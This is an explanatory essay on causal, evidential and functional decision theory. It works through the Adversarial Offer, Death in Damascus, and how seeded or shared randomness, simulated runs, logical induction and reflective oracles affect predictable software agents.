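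The buyer can't change what is in the boxes, so under CDT he considers how likely each one is to be full. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that she predicted he would buy box 1 and box 2, and p₀ his probability that she predicted he would buy nothing. Box 1 is full unless she predicted he would buy it, so its chance of being full is p₀ + p₂. For box 2, the chance is p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is one half or more. A box with at least an even chance of holding $3 is worth at least $1.50 on average, so CDT recommends buying it for $1.

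But the box he buys is full only when her prediction was wrong, which is 25% of the time. He therefore loses 25 cents on average (0.25 × $3 − $1). The buyer will agree with this figure as soon as he has paid, because he can infer from his own choice which box she probably left empty.

An EDT buyer considers, before paying, that choosing a box is evidence that it is empty, so he buys neither. An FDT buyer also declines, because if his decision procedure picks a box, the seller has probably predicted this and left that box empty.

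Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, questions how much results like this matter, arguing that for almost any two theories, someone can find cases where one earns more on average than the other. He also describes a case with several choices over time in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that no theory can earn the most in every problem, but they think a voluntary loss is more serious, partly because it gives other people a reason to put CDT agents in this situation.

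### A coin the seller can sometimes predict

Now suppose the buyer tosses a fair coin to choose a box. If the seller can't predict the result, the box he buys is full half the time and he gains an average of 50 cents. If she recovers the draw with probability q and otherwise guesses, he finds the $3 only when she has to guess and guesses wrong, which happens with probability (1 − q)/2. His average gain is:

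3 × (1 − q)/2 − 1 = 0.5 − 1.5q

The buyer's expected gain is negative when q is above one third. When q is one half, the seller is right 75% of the time and the buyer again loses 25 cents on average.

A seller with a smaller q can still profit by putting less money in the boxes. If the prize is X dollars, at least one box seems to the CDT buyer to be worth X/2 or more, so he will buy whenever X is above 2. He actually receives an average of X(1 − q)/2, which is less than the $1 he pays if X is below 2/(1 − q). Any prize between these limits makes him lose:

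| Chance that the seller recovers the draw (q) | Buyer's average gain with a $3 prize | Prizes at which a CDT buyer loses on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.50 | None |
| 0.1 | $0.35 | $2 to $2.22 |
| 0.2 | $0.20 | $2 to $2.50 |
| 1/3 | $0 | $2 to $3 |
| 0.5 | −$0.25 | $2 to $4 |
| 1 | −$1 | Anything above $2 |

The seller's average profit is highest, at close to q dollars per box, when the prize is just above $2. If she recovers one draw in a hundred (q = 0.01), she makes about a cent per box, which would matter only to a program that buys a great many boxes.

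If the buyer is a program with a seeded random number generator and the seller can replay it, q is 1. The seller could then put a million dollars in whichever box the buyer won't choose and never lose it.

A buyer who knows that the seller has his seed can see that obeying the coin is a mistake, because the seed already determines both what the coin will show and which box she left empty. If the coin shows box 1, then under CDT he should buy box 2. But if his program switches boxes after seeing its draw, the seller's copy of the program will switch too, so she will have left box 2 empty.

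Bias has the same effect as a leaked seed. In Foster's test, GPT-6 Luna chose one action 84% of the time. If a buyer relied on it to choose evenly between the boxes and it chose one box that often, a seller without the seed could always predict that box, and the buyer would lose an average of 52 cents.

When a coin is available, EDT and FDT recommend buying at random if this gains money on average, and buying nothing otherwise. For a $3 prize, the threshold is again q = 1/3. Unlike a CDT buyer, an EDT or FDT buyer stops buying when the seller lowers the prize too far.

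### When the seller responds to the coin

Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that even a coin the seller can't predict doesn't fully protect CDT agents. A buyer who follows CDT never has a reason to prefer the coin. If one box seems better, he should buy that one. If they seem equally good, tossing the coin is worth as much as picking either box. So a buyer who breaks ties alphabetically also follows CDT, and the seller can predict his choice.

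She may also be able to prevent the tie by always putting an extra cent in box 1. A buyer who thinks the boxes are equally likely to hold the $3 then prefers box 1 and has no reason to flip the coin.

Some CDT buyers might still toss a coin when they are indifferent between the boxes. If the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts a toss, she earns the full $1 from anyone who buys at random. But a buyer who expects this may keep his money, because CDT's argument for buying depended on at least one box being full. If he thinks both are empty with probability r, he can be sure only that one of them has at least a (1 − r)/2 chance of being full. With a $3 prize, buying is therefore certain to look profitable to him only if r is below one third.

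The seller can get around the coin if she can watch the buyer decide. She fills the boxes according to which one she thinks he will end up buying, but takes the money out if she sees him toss a coin. Tossing then causes the boxes to be empty, which CDT takes into account. Buying at random loses $1, so the CDT buyer avoids the coin. He instead buys a box as in the original offer and loses 25 cents on average.

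Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine a seller who can see the buyer pull out a coin, or detect in the buyer's brain that he is reciting a counting rhyme. If the buyer is software, whoever runs the machine could detect randomization by logging the buyer's calls to the random number generator.

She could also manage without watching, by raising the prize when the buyer thinks the boxes are probably empty. If he puts the probability that both are empty at 0.9, any prize above $20 will make at least one box seem worth buying. If he then tosses a coin as she predicted, both boxes are empty and she never has to pay the prize.

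These schemes depend on the seller reacting to the buyer's use of a coin, which some people in Oesterheld's 2021 discussion considered unfair. That objection is harder to make when she lowers the prize to exploit a leaked draw, because she responds only to the box she expects him to buy.

### Changing CDT to avoid the loss

One way to repair CDT is to require that choices be ratifiable, meaning that the buyer would still approve of his choice once he knew he would make it. Without a secret coin, none of his options is ratifiable. If he knew he would buy box 1, he would prefer box 2, and vice versa. If he knew he would buy nothing, he would expect both boxes to contain money and want to buy one.

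With a secret coin, buying each box half the time is ratifiable and earns 50 cents on average. Requiring ratifiability also solves the problem of the extra cent. If the seller predicts each box as often as the buyer chooses it, the two boxes are equally attractive when the buyer chooses box 1 about 50.2% of the time.

Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a decision theory should also work for agents who expect to be somewhat predictable. Even a truly random coin does not protect the buyer if the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts a toss. A buyer who knew he would toss would then prefer to keep his dollar, so no option is ratifiable. They think that a buyer who hopes to hide whether he is tossing might as well claim that such predictors are impossible or irrelevant.

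A ratifiability check can also miss a leaked seed. If the buyer randomizes evenly between the boxes and the seller can replay every draw, each box is still full half the time. A buyer who considers only these probabilities therefore values each box at $1.50, although the one he buys is always empty.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also suggest a more cautious version of CDT. The buyer considers several sets of probabilities, including one in which box 1 is probably empty and one in which box 2 is probably empty. He judges each option by the set under which it does worst. Either box then looks like a bad purchase, so he buys neither. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

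This cautious buyer would have a positive reason to toss a secret coin. If exactly one box is full, a coin toss will pick it half the time, whichever box it is, so buying at random is worth 50 cents under both sets of probabilities. If he also takes seriously the possibility that the seller has his seed, buying at random looks bad too, and he declines to buy.

### Paying to avoid the offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the offer so that a CDT buyer without a coin is certain to lose money. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she says she will cancel the offer if he pays her 20 cents. He can't bind himself on Monday to refuse the boxes on Tuesday.

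On Monday, a buyer who follows CDT forecasts his Tuesday choice as he would any other event. He expects to buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays the 20 cents. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers. Philosophers use the term "Dutch book" for a set of deals that guarantees a loss.

A secret coin would prevent this if he were sure to use it on Tuesday, because he would then expect to gain 50 cents. With a leaky coin, he would pay on Monday only if 0.5 − 1.5q were below −0.2, which requires q to be above about 47%.

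Another version of CDT avoids the certain loss without a coin. On Tuesday, the buyer follows the plan he would have committed to on Monday if he could. Buying nothing is better than paying 20 cents, so he never pays to cancel. But the original offer involves only one decision, so he still loses 25 cents on average from it.

### A paid coin in Death in Damascus

In the Adversarial Offer, a buyer who follows causal decision theory (CDT) might use a coin if it is free. In 2014, Arif Ahmed described a case in which using the coin costs a small fee and, under CDT, the agent should not use it. Lu (2018) sets out Ahmed's argument and defends CDT against it in *On Dicing with Death*.

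In the problem Death in Damascus, Death waits in whichever city he predicted the traveller would choose. Ahmed's "Dicing with Death" adds a merchant who offers to toss a coin for the traveller. A traveller who accepts will go to Aleppo on heads and stay in Damascus on tails. Death can predict whether the traveller will accept, but not how the coin will land.

Let survival be worth 10 and death 0, and let d be the probability the traveller assigns to Death being in Damascus. Going to Aleppo is worth 10d and staying in Damascus is worth 10(1 − d). These add up to 10, so the better option is always worth at least 5. The coin toss is worth 5 minus the fee, so CDT never recommends it, however small the fee is. Yet a traveller who pays for the toss survives half the time, while one who refuses almost always dies.

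In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) use a version in which life is worth $1,000 and the coin costs $1. CDT refuses the coin because it values the coin at $499 and the better city at $500 or more. Soares and Levinstein doubt that even committed defenders of CDT would refuse it in practice. EDT recommends buying the coin because travellers who buy it are more likely to survive. FDT recommends buying it because Death is running a copy of the traveller's decision procedure, so if the procedure picked a city, Death would be there.

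If the merchant's coin is a seeded generator that Death can rerun, Death will be in whichever city it selects, so all three theories recommend against spending $1 on it. If Death recovers the draw with probability q, a traveller who buys the coin survives with probability (1 − q)/2. EDT and FDT value the coin at 500(1 − q) − 1 dollars, compared with $0 for picking a city without it, so they recommend buying it if q is below 99.8%. In the Adversarial Offer with a $3 prize, a coin stops being worth using once q reaches one third, because the buyer can decline the offer at no charge. The traveller has no such option, so the coin is worth $1 even if Death recovers most draws.

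Soares and Levinstein accept that some other version of CDT might recommend the coin, so they add a case in which the traveller can also pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Overall, the trip is worth $500 if the traveller dies there, because the dead get to speak with the gods, but it loses $1 if Death is elsewhere. Wherever Death is, at least one of the cities is better than the mountain, so CDT rules out the mountain. A CDT traveller picks a city, meets Death there and gets nothing, while an FDT traveller climbs and gets $500.

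With a free coin that Death couldn't predict, the CDT traveller could choose between the cities by tossing it, and would also average $500. If Death could reproduce the toss, the traveller would again get nothing.

### Breaking the tie

Defenders of CDT reply that the traveller does not need to buy a coin, because deliberation itself ends in something like a random choice. James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT, describes deliberation as a gradual process. In one of Soares and Levinstein's examples, a traveller is 90% sure of staying in Damascus and would have to pay $1 to reach Aleppo. Staying is then worth $100 and fleeing $899, so the traveller leans further towards fleeing. But as the traveller becomes more likely to flee, Death becomes more likely to be in Aleppo. The process stops when the traveller is 50.05% likely to stay, where the two options are equally good.

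The traveller then needs a way to break the tie. The philosopher William Harper thought the traveller should let a chance device with these odds choose the city. Joyce thinks the traveller may pick either city by any method. Soares and Levinstein assume that a CDT agent would use a mental coin, which they call "pseudo-random" because the agent can't see a pattern in it but Death knows how it will land. Such an agent always dies, and about half the time it has also paid $1 to reach Aleppo.

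Lu argues that Death could not know the traveller's final pick. If Harper is right, the traveller already has a free coin and has no reason to pay for another. Even if Joyce is right, the traveller has no reason for the final pick, so Death can't work it out by following the traveller's reasoning. A perfect simulation of the traveller would end in the same tie.

This argument fails for a program, which needs code to break the tie before it can act. Anyone with a copy of the program can run that code too, and will get the same result whether the tie-break is alphabetical or a draw from a reproducible seed. Even if the program can't predict its own draw, Death can learn the result by running the copy first. Harper's defence explicitly assumed that Death can't predict the result of the traveller's chance device, internal or external. That assumption is false when the seed is reproducible, though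 a private key can make it true.

Lu also doubts that Death could learn from past behaviour, because people don't meet Death often enough to leave a record. Someone with a copy of the agent can create such a record by running the copy through the meeting a thousand times.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses Ahmed's case in a blog post, *Dicing with death*. He distinguishes four situations according to whether Death can predict the tie-break, the merchant's coin, both or neither. The table gives his average payoffs, with survival worth 10, and adds how each situation could arise for software:

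| What Death can predict | CDT traveller | EDT traveller | How this could arise for software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 5 minus the fee | Both draws depend on private keys |
| Only the merchant's coin | 5 | 0 | The tie-break uses a private key, but Death has the coin's seed |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 5 minus the fee | Death can rerun the agent, but the coin uses fresh physical randomness |
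| Both | 0 | 0 | Death can rerun both |

Schwarz counts the first two situations in CDT's favour, which assumes that an EDT traveller can't choose to use the tie-break as a free coin. But a program can normally call its own generator at any time. EDT would then recommend doing so, and the EDT traveller would also earn 5.

Ahmed's objection to CDT applies only when Death can predict the tie-break but not the coin. Schwarz argues that CDT doesn't recommend staying undecided then. An undecided traveller is certain to die, so going straight to either city looks better than leaving the choice to the tie-break. But a traveller who resolves to go to Aleppo would rather stay in Damascus, and vice versa. A traveller who resolves to buy the coin would rather go straight to Aleppo, which seems to offer the same chance of survival without the fee. CDT therefore doesn't approve of anything the traveller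 could settle on.

Schwarz, who calls himself a friend of CDT, finds this "a little awkward" but not absurd. To make refusing the coin seem more reasonable, he imagines that the traveller would lose both arms by using it. He suggests that decision theory may have no advice here, or that CDT needs an extra rule for choosing among unstable options. One such rule would pick the option with the highest expected value, calculated on the assumption that the option is chosen, and this would favour the coin. A program with a replayable tie-break and a private coin would then use the coin and survive half the time, but only because of the extra rule.

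### A penalty kick

Lu also argues that CDT would be right to refuse the coin even if Death could predict the tie-break. He compares two penalty kicks against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of shots. The kicker has a gadget that randomizes the direction of the shot with an electric shock, which leaves a small scar. In one case, the goalkeeper watches the kicker's muscles until the last moment, so the gadget deprives him of useful information. In the other, he chooses a side when the kicker walks onto the pitch, then closes his eyes. Lu thinks the kicker should use the gadget only in the first case, and that people who favour Ahmed's coin confuse the two cases.

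But the gadget also raises the kicker's chance of scoring from 1% to 50% in the second case if the goalkeeper's early predictions are as good as his record suggests and he can't foresee the shock's effect. Lu accepts that CDT agents would do badly in Ahmed's case if it were possible and they could not randomize for free. He blames the situation, as CDT's defenders do in Newcomb's problem. There is no such disagreement if the goalkeeper knows the gadget's seed, because he can then save the shot in either case and the kicker gets only the scar.

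### Whether software can always randomize

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) argues that the assumption of independent randomness is "almost always satisfied for artificial agents in practice." Besides the source code, a predictor would need the exact state of the machine, including its pseudorandom generator, and the exact content of any unpredictable inputs, such as video streams or the output of a hardware random number generator.

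This view is reasonable if the adversary has only the agent's code. It is less reassuring if the adversary runs the agent's machine, because a full snapshot copies the state of the random number generator and the adversary may also control the inputs.

Oesterheld and colleagues think a theory of choice should assume as little as possible about the problems an agent will face. They can imagine agents that have no independent randomness, and it seems odd to them that a theory should depend on such cases being rare.

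They also object to a common reason for requiring agents to randomize, which is to minimize regret, or how much less an agent earns than the best single option would have paid. In their simplified version of the Adversarial Offer, a safe option always pays 0.5, while the other option pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option on this problem and 0 otherwise. An agent that always takes the safe option earns 0.5 but has a regret of 0.5, because the other option would have paid 1.

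If the agent can randomize independently, it can eliminate this regret by mixing evenly between the two options. Both then pay 0.5 on average, so the agent earns no more than before. If the problem is set up using a replay of the agent's actual draw, the risky option pays nothing whenever the agent takes it, so mixing evenly earns only 0.25 on average.

In one version of Newcomb's problem, minimizing regret lowers an agent's earnings even when the agent's randomness is independent. If the agent takes the first option with probability p, that option pays 1/4 + p/2 and the second pays p/4 more. An agent that always takes the first option earns 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25. One that always takes the second option has no regret but earns only 0.25.

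Their own theory doesn't require randomness. It describes an agent that faces a long series of decisions and considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and predicts a reward. The agent must keep testing any hypothesis that predicts more than the agent expects to earn, and may reject it only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the prediction. In the simplified offer, one hypothesis recommends the safe option and predicts a reward of 0.5. The reward never falls short of that, so the agent learns to take the safe option almost every time.

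A more general theorem shows that if the agent can easily identify an option with a guaranteed payoff, its average earnings will eventually be at least that high. Refusing to buy a box guarantees no loss, so an agent of this kind that faced the Adversarial Offer repeatedly would eventually stop losing money on average, even if the seller could reproduce every random draw. The theorem doesn't limit how much the agent might lose while learning.

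## When the prediction is itself a run of the agent

The buyer in the Adversarial Offer knew that his own money was at stake. If the buyer is a program and the seller predicts its choice by running a copy, it may not know this. When both runs get the same inputs, neither can tell whether it is spending real money or only determining where the seller puts her money.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a version of the offer built on this idea. The seller first simulates the buyer. If the simulated buyer takes one of the two boxes, the seller puts $3 in the other. If it takes neither, she puts the $3 in a box chosen at random. The real buyer may then buy one box for $1.

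Both runs follow the same policy, so the result depends on whether their random draws can differ. The runs have independent coins if their draws are unrelated, and a shared coin if both get the same draw. With independent coins, a buyer who picks each box with equal probability gets the full box half the time and earns an average of 50 cents, the most any policy can earn. With a shared coin, the real buyer always picks the same box as the simulated buyer, and that box is empty.

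| Buyer's policy | Average with independent coins | Average with a shared coin |
|---|---|---|
| Buy nothing | $0 | $0 |
| Always buy box 1 | −$1 | −$1 |
| Buy either box with equal probability | $0.50 | −$1 |

A program and the seller's copy of it share a coin if both start from the same seed. Their coins are independent if each run draws its own random bits from a physical source.

### Neal's simulated participant

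CDT can recommend a different choice to an agent that doesn't know which run it is. Neal reaches this conclusion by asking how a predictor in Newcomb's problem could be right almost every time. A predictor could do better than chance by sorting people into groups and looking up what each group usually does. But a description detailed enough for near-perfect accuracy would fit only one person, so there would be no earlier cases to learn from. Some choices also depend on accidents, such as whether a memory surfaces or a pencil breaks during a calculation. Neal concludes that an accuracy of, say, 99.99% would require a detailed simulation of the participant's thoughts and surroundings.

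He assumes that a mind's consciousness depends on how it works and not on what it is made of. The simulated participant would then be conscious too, and a person facing the boxes could not tell whether they were the real participant or the simulated one. Suppose they give each possibility a probability of one half. If they are simulated, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real opaque box. If they are real, taking one box costs $1,000. Under CDT, the advantage of taking one box is therefore:

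0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

This figure doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy or on what the other run does. EDT recommends taking one box here, so the two theories agree.

The calculation assumes that a simulated participant cares how much money the real one gets. If it didn't, only the possibility of being real would matter to it, and CDT would again recommend both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre, since the two have nearly identical thoughts and neither knows which it is. Software can easily satisfy this assumption. For example, every copy of a trading program has the same goal of making money for the fund.

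Neal acknowledges that some people may not accept this as a Newcomb problem, because the participant no longer knows that the boxes are already filled. If they don't accept it, he would say that a Newcomb problem with a nearly perfect predictor is impossible. For less accurate predictors that rely on groups, he thinks people should take both boxes.

### Several simulations

Neal expects that any simulation of a person would be somewhat unreliable, so a predictor might run several, with random variations, and follow the majority. He considers only participants who randomize deliberately, with independent coins in every run, and doesn't model the simulation errors. With three simulations, the best policy is to take one box with probability 0.99983, for a gain of eight cents, as under the majority rule described earlier.

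This mix is not ratifiable for a participant who knows they are real, but Neal shows that it is for one who doesn't know. There are four runs, so the participant has a 1/4 chance of being real and a 3/4 chance of being simulated. A simulated participant's choice matters only if the other two simulations disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability of taking one box. The advantage of taking one box is then:

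(3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − (1/4) × $1,000

This is zero when p is 0.99983, so the participant has no reason to abandon the mix. But always taking both boxes is also ratifiable. If every other run takes both, a single run can't change the majority, so it might as well take both too. A CDT participant could therefore settle on that policy and leave with $1,000.

Neal argues that the gain from randomizing refutes the idea that the real and simulated participants are one person who must make the same choice. The gain exists only if the coins are independent. With a shared coin, all four runs would make the same choice, and randomizing would earn about $167 less on average than always taking one box.

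People can also "randomize" in their heads. In Neal's example, a participant takes one box if the digits of their phone number add up to an even number. The participant is unlikely to know the answer before doing the sum, but an accurate simulation would get the same answer. A seeded generator works the same way. Even a real coin toss might not prevent prediction, because a predictor that simulates the participant's surroundings might simulate the toss accurately too.

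### Participants that are programs

Most of Neal's paper concerns human participants, but he notes that simulation would be easy if the participant were an AI running on an ordinary digital computer. If the AI's surroundings were also artificial, with no video or other input from outside, the predictor could run a duplicate on a faster computer and get a perfect prediction before the original started to deliberate.

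He calls this an interesting problem but not the standard one, and he isn't sure that the right choice for an AI is the same as for a person. One difficulty is whether two identical runs in identical surroundings are two conscious beings or one. If they are two, he asks whether a single computer that performs every operation twice to catch errors would also contain two. He also asks whether, if they are one, a barely visible difference in colour between the two environments would make them two. He wonders whether the answer matters.

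The number of minds involved matters for Neal's version of the CDT argument, in which the participant is equally likely to be either of two beings. It doesn't affect how much a policy earns. The payoffs in the box example depend on whether the two runs can draw different numbers.

### Deriving the best policy from CDT

Cooper and colleagues asked whether a CDT agent's uncertainty about which run it is can always lead it to the best advance policy, the one with the highest average payoff among those it could commit to beforehand.

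The agent needs a rule for judging how likely it is to be each run. One rule makes these probabilities proportional to the expected number of runs of each kind. Suppose a predictor in Newcomb's problem tosses a coin. On heads, it decides at random whether to fill the opaque box. On tails, it simulates the agent and uses the simulation's choice as its prediction, so it is right 75% of the time overall. There is a real run in both cases but a simulated run only on tails, so the agent gives itself a one-third chance of being simulated. Under CDT, taking one box is then worth about $332,667 more than taking both, and it is also the best policy to choose in advance.

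Some predictors don't correspond to any fixed number of runs. Suppose a predictor fills the box with probability 4p(1 − p). It always fills the box when p is one half, and never does when the agent is certain to take one box or certain to take both. No finite sample of choices can produce this response, because an agent that mixes evenly will sometimes happen to take one box in every sampled run, as an agent that always takes one box does. The predictor would then have to fill the box for the first agent and leave it empty for the second, although the two samples are identical.

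To deal with cases like this, Cooper and colleagues look only at how the predictor responds to small changes in the agent's probabilities. They prove that if the response varies smoothly, the best advance policy is ratifiable under CDT given some beliefs the agent can hold about which run it is. Other policies may be ratifiable too. In one of their examples, the agent's twin tends to act as the agent does. Three policies are ratifiable there, and one of them, cooperating 36% of the time, earns less than any other policy.

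The result does not extend to predictors whose response can jump when the agent's probabilities change slightly. Cooper and colleagues imagine a demon that poisons a bottle of wine if it predicts any chance that the agent will drink it. An agent that is certain not to drink can infer that the wine is safe, and then has a reason to drink it. They proved that no reasonable rule an agent could use to judge which run it is can solve every problem of this kind.

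The box example shows that the result also requires independent coins. With independent coins, mixing evenly is both the best policy to choose in advance and the only ratifiable one. With a shared coin, the best policy is to buy nothing, but a CDT agent won't follow it. Suppose the agent expects both runs to buy nothing. If it is the simulated run, its choice doesn't affect the outcome, because the real run won't buy. If it is the real run, the $3 is equally likely to be in either box, so it expects to gain 50 cents by buying one. An agent that gives itself any chance of being the real run therefore prefers to buy.

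Dropping the ratifiability requirement doesn't help, because at least one box always looks worth buying, as in the original offer. If the seller's copy uses the same seed, the agent still loses $1, even though it is uncertain which run it is.

### How functional decision theory treats a seed

FDT reaches the best policy without identifying which run is the prediction, because both runs carry out the same decision procedure. The random number generator is part of that procedure, so if the code, seed and inputs are the same in both runs, the generator picks the same box in both. An FDT buyer therefore values the policy of buying the box that the generator picks at −$1, and buys nothing.

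The two runs can differ only if they receive different information. If the real buyer reads a fresh random bit just before choosing, and the simulated buyer reads an unrelated bit, they pick different boxes half the time. The policy is then worth 50 cents, and FDT recommends it. The seller's run must not include the real buyer's bit. If it does, she can see which box the simulated buyer picks, even if the bit itself is hidden from her.

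A program can profit more from a secret that identifies the real run than from a coin flip. Suppose the buyer's owner stores the hash of a long password in the program but gives the password only to the real run. The program buys box 2 if it has the right password and box 1 if it doesn't. The simulated run has no password, so it picks box 1, and the seller puts the $3 in box 2. The real run then buys box 2 and makes a $2 profit every time. In Newcomb's problem, a similar program could take one box without the password and both boxes with it, and collect $1,001,000. But a seller who reads the code can see the password check and refuse to deal with the program.

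### Treating a calculation as chance

One objection to FDT's treatment of seeds is that an agent usually doesn't know what its generator will produce before running it. It might therefore be reasonable to treat the output as chance, just as card players treat a shuffled deck as random even though the order is already fixed.

An agent that doesn't know the seed has ordinary uncertainty, but one that knows the seed and hasn't had time to do the calculation is uncertain about a mathematical fact. Standard probability theory can't represent the second kind of uncertainty, because it gives every provable statement a probability of 1.

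In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed a way to assign probabilities to such facts. Their method works like a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and its price serves as the statement's probability. The method sets prices so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

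Consider a series of statements such as "the generator's draw in round n picks box 1." Let tᵢ be 1 if statement i is true and 0 if it is false. A trader can bet more on some rounds than on others, which amounts to giving each round a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. The series counts as pseudorandom with frequency p if the weighted share of true statements approaches p:

(w₁t₁ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) → p

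This must hold for every efficient way of choosing the weights, including those that use the market's prices, as long as the weights add up to infinity. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, under this condition, the price of statement n when the market first has to judge it also approaches p. If the draws were fair and the price stayed at 40 cents, a trader could keep buying shares worth 50 cents on average and make unlimited profits.

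The theorem describes the long run and applies only to draws that take too long to calculate before the market has to set a price. The standard example is a digit of π too far along to compute in time, which gets a 10% probability of being a 7. An ordinary generator takes a fraction of a second to run. If its seed were visible, traders could calculate each draw, and the prices would approach $0 or $1.

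The objection is therefore right about a single draw. An agent that can't calculate the result in time can reasonably give each box a probability of one half. But the agent can easily prove that two runs with the same seed will pick the same box, even without knowing which box that will be. The price of a bet that the two runs pick different boxes would therefore fall towards zero. The agent should treat the generator as one coin that both runs share, and a buyer who follows a shared coin loses $1 every time.

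### Reflective oracles

Prediction becomes harder still when two agents try to predict each other. Suppose two programs play matching pennies, and each can read the other's code. If each runs the other to predict its choice, the simulations never end. Even without simulation, two deterministic programs could not both predict correctly and act on their predictions. The program that wins when the coins match would choose the same side as its opponent, while the opponent would choose the opposite side, and no pair of choices satisfies both.

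*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids the contradiction by randomizing the answers to some questions. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program can't work out by itself. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?", where M may itself use the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random.

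A program can ask the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, and then do the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so either fixed answer would be wrong. If the oracle instead answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle may answer randomly.

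Fallenstein and colleagues use such an oracle to build agents that follow CDT. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, let u(0) and u(1) be the expected payoffs of an agent's two actions. The agent asks the oracle about a program that outputs 1 with this probability:

(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2

This is above one half when action 1 is better and below one half when action 0 is better, so the agent takes the action that the oracle's answer indicates. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may choose at random for the agent.

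In matching pennies, let action 1 be heads, and let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0. Suppose the player who wants to match (the matcher) plays heads with probability m, and the other player plays heads with probability h. For the matcher, heads is worth h on average and tails 1 − h, so the formula gives h. For the other player, it gives 1 − m. If h were above one half, the matcher would always play heads, so the other player would always play tails, which contradicts the assumption. A similar contradiction follows if h is below one half. The oracle's answers are therefore consistent only if both players choose heads exactly half the time.

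This is the Nash equilibrium of the game. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that produces it. The agents don't need a list of the other players, because they treat those players as part of their surroundings, like any other process they might need to predict.

The proof assumes that the oracle's random answers are independent, even when two programs ask the same question. Independence is not enough if a player can see the oracle's answers in advance. If the player who wants the coins to differ can see the random answer that will decide the other's move, that player can win every round, although both still play heads half the time. If both could see each other's answers before choosing, the original contradiction would return.

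No ordinary computer could run a full reflective oracle. But Fallenstein and colleagues show that for a finite set of questions, with a limit on how many each program may ask, one can find suitable answer probabilities by solving an ordinary game for its equilibrium. Programs could use this limited oracle, but its answers would still have to be drawn at random from those probabilities. If a seeded generator made the draws, a player with the seed could know every answer in advance.
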